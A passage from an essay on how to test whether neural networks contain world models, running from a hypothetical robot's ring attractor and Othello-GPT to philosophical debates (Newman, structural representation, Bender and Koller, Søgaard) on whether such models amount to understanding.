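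A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 has similar limits. They took it to show that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Li and colleagues note that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

Richens and colleagues' argument also doesn't specify what form the model takes. It could be spread over thousands of local rules, with no circle or attractor for a researcher to find. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, so an agent that meets its conditions may still fail when the environment changes, for example when a door starts to stick.

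### Matching tests to explanations

The table shows which explanations each test can exclude if a claimed structure passes it. "Weakens" means the explanation becomes less likely but isn't excluded. The last two tests examine what the whole model does, so they can't show by themselves that a particular structure is genuine.

| Rival explanation | Surrogate data | Controls | Moving the state | Matching histories | Changed world |
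|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis produced the shape | Excludes | Weakens | Excludes | – | – |
| The architecture produced it | – | Excludes | Weakens | – | – |
| The probe did the work | – | Excludes | Weakens | – | – |
| The network stored examples | – | – | – | Excludes | Excludes |
| The network counts words or events | – | Weakens | – | Excludes | Weakens |
| The network combines local rules | – | – | – | Weakens | Weakens |

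These entries apply if each test is done well. For example, the map used to move the state should be simple, and the changed world should lie outside the training data.

A hypothetical example shows how the tests work together. A recurrent network of 200 units controls a simulated robot that has to find its charger in a dark room. The network receives the direction of the charger at the start and, at every step, a sensor reading of how far the robot has just turned. It outputs commands to the wheels. Someone plots the network's states, sees a ring, and claims that the network tracks the robot's heading with a ring attractor.

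The researcher should first check whether the ring is an artefact. PCA can produce waves from a random walk, but these depend on elapsed time, so the researcher should compare network states from widely separated times when the robot faces the same way. If the network has a genuine compass, these states will fall at the same place on the ring. Searching for rings in 1,000 surrogate recordings would show how often smoothness alone produces one as clear. The claim is also about how states move, which a plot of visited states cannot establish. To test this, the researcher should hold the turn input at zero and start the network at 360 points around the ring, each pushed slightly off it. The states should return to the ring and keep their angles. If they all move to the same four angles, the network has four attractors rather than a ring.

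As controls, the researcher repeats these measurements on networks with random weights and trains a linear probe on the raw record of turns. The robot's total rotation is the sum of its turns, so it is a linear function of that record. Heading is not, once the robot can turn full circle, because rotations of 10 and 370 degrees leave it facing the same way. The runs should include robots that spin round several times, so that a linear probe can't recover heading from the raw record.

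The researcher then uses half of the runs to fit a linear map between position on the ring and heading, and keeps the map fixed. Moving the state a quarter of the way around the ring, as if the robot had turned 90 degrees further left, should make the robot steer 90 degrees too far to the right. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction should not have this effect.

Matching histories are easy to construct here. A quarter-turn to the left and three quarter-turns to the right end at the same heading, so they should lead to the same point on the ring and the same commands afterwards. Two left turns of 45 degrees and two of 90 degrees should lead to different points, but a network that only counted turns would not distinguish them.

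Finally, the researcher makes the floor slippery, so that each command turns the robot only half as far, while the sensor still reports the true rotation. If the ring tracks heading, each command should move the state half as far around the ring, and the robot should keep turning until it faces the charger. If the network had only been adding up its own commands, the state would move twice as far as the robot had really turned, and the robot would stop too early and miss the charger.

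## Would a world model amount to understanding?

Suppose the robot in the dark room passes every test. The ring in its network is genuine, training produced it, and the robot steers by it even on a slippery floor. It would still be unclear whether a position on the ring is about the robot's heading or merely matches it. Even if it is about the heading, that wouldn't show that the robot understands anything, since a street map is about a town without understanding it.

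### Why a match alone shows little

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because almost anything can have almost any structure.

Newman defines two systems as sharing a structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that two members of the first system are related exactly when their partners in the second are. In his example, a sheet of paper has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing and the group share a structure, although the dots are nothing like people.

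Suppose that Ann knows Bea, Bea knows Cal, Cal knows Dan and Dan knows Ann, while the other two pairs are strangers. We can take any four states of an untrained network, s₁ to s₄, and call two of them "linked" if they are s₁ and s₂, s₂ and s₃, s₃ and s₄, or s₄ and s₁. The links between the states then match the friendships exactly. The same four states could match any other group of four people, because four objects make six pairs, each either linked or not, and some relation between the states produces each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Knowing that some relation between the states has the structure of the friendships therefore tells us only that there are four states. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains why this fails as an account of knowledge. On its view, we should have to discover facts about the world, but here only the number of objects is left to discover.

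Newman also argued that requiring a real relation, rather than a mere list of pairs like "linked", doesn't avoid the problem. He considered four objects, one of which is related to each of the other three. If that one is named with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, then "named in different alphabets" is a real relation with exactly that pattern. Requiring an important relation would take some way to tell which relations are important, and Russell's theory provides none because it specifies only the relation's pattern.

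Newman's objection doesn't apply to every claim about structure. He accepted that a claim is informative if it concerns a definite relation. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, similarly distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many objects there are. On the other, we know how they are related but not which is which, and that is a great deal of knowledge.

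People who study neural networks can choose the relation in advance, usually the distance between activations. Søgaard (2025) defends language models against Newman's objection in this way in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. If the twelve months' activations lay around a circle in random order, the chance that they would be in calendar order, in either direction, would be about 1 in 20 million. Finding the months arranged in a circle in calendar order is therefore not trivial in Newman's sense, even if word statistics explain it.

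But a circle of twelve points also matches the hours on a clock face and the twelve notes of an octave. Choosing a relation inside the network doesn't determine which of these the circle is about.

### A match that the system uses

According to theories of *structural representation*, it depends on how the system uses the match. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, which Søgaard draws on, the system must be sensitive to the relation among its own states, the corresponding relation in the world must matter for its task, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds. If a model answered questions about the calendar by moving around its circle, the circle would represent months rather than hours, because the model's success would depend on the order of the months.

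Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, interpret this as a claim about causes. In a rat's hippocampus, the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, which gives the rat a kind of map. They imagine an experiment that distorts this pattern while the rat is in a familiar maze. If the rat navigates by the map, it should get worse at finding food, and a larger distortion should do more harm. (They add that a better match helps only up to a point, because a map with every detail would be slow to use.)

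A critic might say that only the map in the rat's brain has any effect, and that its match with the maze makes no difference. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map determines what the rat does, but whether the rat finds food also depends on the maze. If a distorted map made the rat fail, rebuilding the maze to fit that map would let the rat succeed again.

The same reasoning applies to a network that tracks a board position, such as Othello-GPT. When its internal state is edited to represent an opponent's disc as the player's own, the network stops predicting moves that depended on trapping that disc. Leaving out those moves is a mistake if the disc on the real board is unchanged, but correct if it has changed colour too. The edited state is the same in both cases, so whether the network is right depends on whether that state matches the board.

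### Does a thermostat represent the temperature?

The rule z′ = 0.5z + e, which settles at 2e, describes an idealised thermostat if z is the temperature of the room and e is 10. A room at 12 degrees warms to 16, then 18, then 19, and approaches 20. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as it warms, and its shape controls the heater. Twenty degrees is an attractor of the room, strip and heater together. If we disconnect the heater, the strip still bends with the temperature, but the room no longer returns to 20 degrees.

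The strip's shapes match the possible temperatures, since a warmer room bends it further. It can also cause errors, as when a candle held near it in a cold room makes the heater turn off. The strip therefore looks much like a structural representation, and the philosopher Alex Morgan has argued that detectors in general meet the definition. That would be a problem for the theory, because requiring structure was meant to separate maps and models from devices that merely react.

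Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the thermostat does not depend on the order of the strip's shapes. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the thermostat would still work, provided that this shape set the heater correctly. A map, by contrast, is useless if its towns are in the wrong places.

They also argue that a detector only reacts, while a model can run independently of what it represents. Someone who knows a route well may simply turn left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation is guided partly by the map in the device, which can also plan a trip for next week. Rats seem to do something similar, because while they rest or plan, their place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes.

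Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that such conditions rescue the theory. A cell in a cricket's ear switches on when a bat's ultrasound arrives. Its firing rate when on might be 50 times its rate when off, and the ultrasound might have 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. The relation between the two firing rates maps onto the relation between the two frequencies, and the cricket escapes from bats because the cell is on at the right times. On a loose definition, this simple detector is a structural representation. A stricter definition requires the system to use the relations between its states, as a traveller uses the distances between the dots on a map. Artiga thinks this excludes the cricket's cell, but worries that the extra conditions, rather than structure as such, then provide the explanation.

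The board network is a difficult case for the stricter definition. Researchers can read each of the 64 squares separately from the network's state, so the state might be just 64 separate detectors. It would be more like a map if later layers handled neighbouring squares the same way everywhere on the board. The local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT don't settle this, because they describe how the network computes the position, not how it uses the position to choose moves.

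The argument about the scrambled strip also has a weakness. The thermostat still works after the change only if the connection between strip and heater changes too. If we allow that, we could also scramble the network's representation of the board and adjust the later layers to compensate, or scramble a map and give its reader a table of corrections. Whether structure matters therefore depends on how much of the rest of the system we hold fixed.

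### Form without meaning

Understanding may require more than a state that represents the world. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to achieve. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

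The argument has some force because text does leave out the things it is about. It implies that Othello-GPT, which received only lists of moves, doesn't know what "E3" means, however accurately its state matches the board. The argument doesn't apply to the thermostat, which is in direct contact with the warmth of the room but has no language.

### Reference from structure

Søgaard divides meaning into *inferential* meaning, which concerns relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and *referential* meaning, which connects expressions with the world. He argues that language models must have inferential meaning, because they are too small to memorise most of their training text and so have to infer what comes next. He suspects that Bender and Koller would accept this if pressed, even though they write that "learning meaning requires more than form".

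Søgaard bases his argument for reference on translation. Models of different languages arrange their words in similar shapes, so researchers can match the words of one language with those of another without a dictionary. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning. Researchers have also found matches between language models and image models, and between language models and recordings of brain activity. Søgaard calls this *weak* reference, because it connects words with another representation of the world instead of the world itself.

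Such matching needs a large vocabulary. A circle of evenly spaced English months fits onto a circle of German ones in 24 ways, because we can turn it to any of twelve positions and also flip it over. Only one of those ways matches every month with its correct translation. To find it, we need asymmetries, such as January being close to words for skiing.

A match between two languages doesn't show that either is connected to the world, since both could reflect shared habits of writing. A match with images is better evidence, because the image model received information that didn't come from text. Even then, a sceptic who shares Bender and Koller's view can accept the match but deny that it amounts to meaning.

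Søgaard also requires a world model to cover a good share of everyday concepts, which lets him avoid saying that a water clock understands time. The requirement excludes the thermostat, and it seems to exclude a network that models only Othello, even if its state matches the board perfectly. He admits that there is no principled cut-off.

Other philosophers think reference depends on history. A man is called James because people named him James and others picked up the name, and a language model might likewise inherit the reference of words from the people who wrote its training text. Søgaard objects that this is too generous, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would inherit reference too. Some restrict reference to chatbots that have learned from human feedback. Søgaard replies that feedback training might leave a model's weights unchanged, in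 which case the chatbot would understand language but an identical earlier copy would not. He thinks internal structure and history can both fix reference. Colour words may depend more on structure, and proper names more on history.

### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) begin with the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

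*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern becomes active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and its activity is strongest only when the bridge is present. When researchers fixed this activity at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the pattern affects the output. The false claim also illustrates that a system can apply a concept wrongly, which they also consider a mark of a concept.

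*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. *Principled understanding* replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that unifies them. A proposed example is networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to handle new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. The merging states of the parity network are a similar case on a small scale.

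By these distinctions, the board network has something like state-of-the-world understanding of the game, because its state tracks the changing position and affects its moves. But it lacks principled understanding of how discs change colour if it works out the position with many separate rules about particular squares. The thermostat's strip affects the heater and can be wrong, but it responds to only one quantity, so it has nothing to connect that quantity to.

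Beckmann and Queloz also argue that one model can contain both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. If so, we can't answer the question for a model as a whole. A language model might understand the rules of addition, for instance, but answer a geography question from word associations.

### Doing without understanding or representation

Li and colleagues would drop the word "understanding". The best reason to do so is that people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a system understands. Under Li and colleagues' conditions for a world model, the thermostat has none, because it learned nothing and the temperature is already explicit in its input. The board network has one, but they note that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

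This makes the research easier, but it leaves out what someone needs to know before relying on a model's medical advice, such as how the model will handle an unusual patient. The definition of a world model only requires the model to represent the patient's present state, which wouldn't show that it can predict the effect of a drug.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned the idea of representation itself. In 1995 he proposed that cognition may be less like a computer than like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A different device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but the governor has no such steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously influence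 each other, and van Gelder argued that equations for this mutual influence explain the governor better than the claim that the angle represents the speed.

In this view, attractors are central but aren't models of anything. They explain why the engine returns to a steady speed after a disturbance and why the room returns to 20 degrees. Van Gelder would not need to find a representation of 20 degrees in the thermostat. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the engine's speed, because their angle carries information about it and the valve uses that information.

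The board network is harder to explain without representation. It has to keep or reconstruct the position from a list of moves, whereas a thermostat is continually affected by the room itself. We could still describe the network purely as a dynamical system by following all its activations through its layers. But if we say it represents D3 as the player's own, we can predict which moves will appear and disappear after an edit without calculating all those activations. The governor has so few moving parts that describing it in terms of representation saves almost no work.

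### Where the verdicts part

The table applies each view to the two cases, assuming that the board network passes the tests of the previous section.

| View | Thermostat | Board network |
|---|---|---|
| Form alone gives no meaning | Doesn't apply | No meaning if it learned only from lists of moves |
| Structural representation | A detector | A representation if it uses relations between squares |
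| Structure can give reference | Far too narrow | Right kind of structure, but probably too narrow |
| Understanding is grasping connections | None | Tracks the state of the game, may lack its principles |
| Ask only about world models | None | Has one |
| Dynamics without representation | Fully explained by its attractor | Possible in principle, but cumbersome |

None of these views implies that the thermostat understands temperature, although it reliably settles at the right one. They differ on the board network, and evidence could settle some of that disagreement. To test whether the network uses relations between squares, researchers could alter how its later layers handle one pair of neighbouring squares. If this affects other pairs, the network probably has a shared way of handling neighbours. To test whether it uses principles, researchers could briefly train it on a slightly different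 rule in one corner of the board and see whether it applies the new rule elsewhere.

The board experiments show that a network can recover the state of a game from symbols alone. Bender and Koller's argument would therefore be wrong if it meant that training on form could never produce a match with the world. Further probing of the network cannot refute the other reading, which is that such a match is not meaning without contact with real boards or an intention to communicate.

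Comparing identical copies of a network can show whether we disagree about the network or about the word "understanding". Suppose one copy of the board network learned from simulated games, and another acquired exactly the same weights while playing people on a real board. They would respond in the same way to every edit and every new position. Someone who says that only the second understands Othello is making understanding depend on history, and has to defend that as a view about what the word means. How many concepts a model must cover before we call it understanding is also a question about the word. We can measure whether a network covers one game or ten thousand topics, but that doesn't determine where to draw the line.
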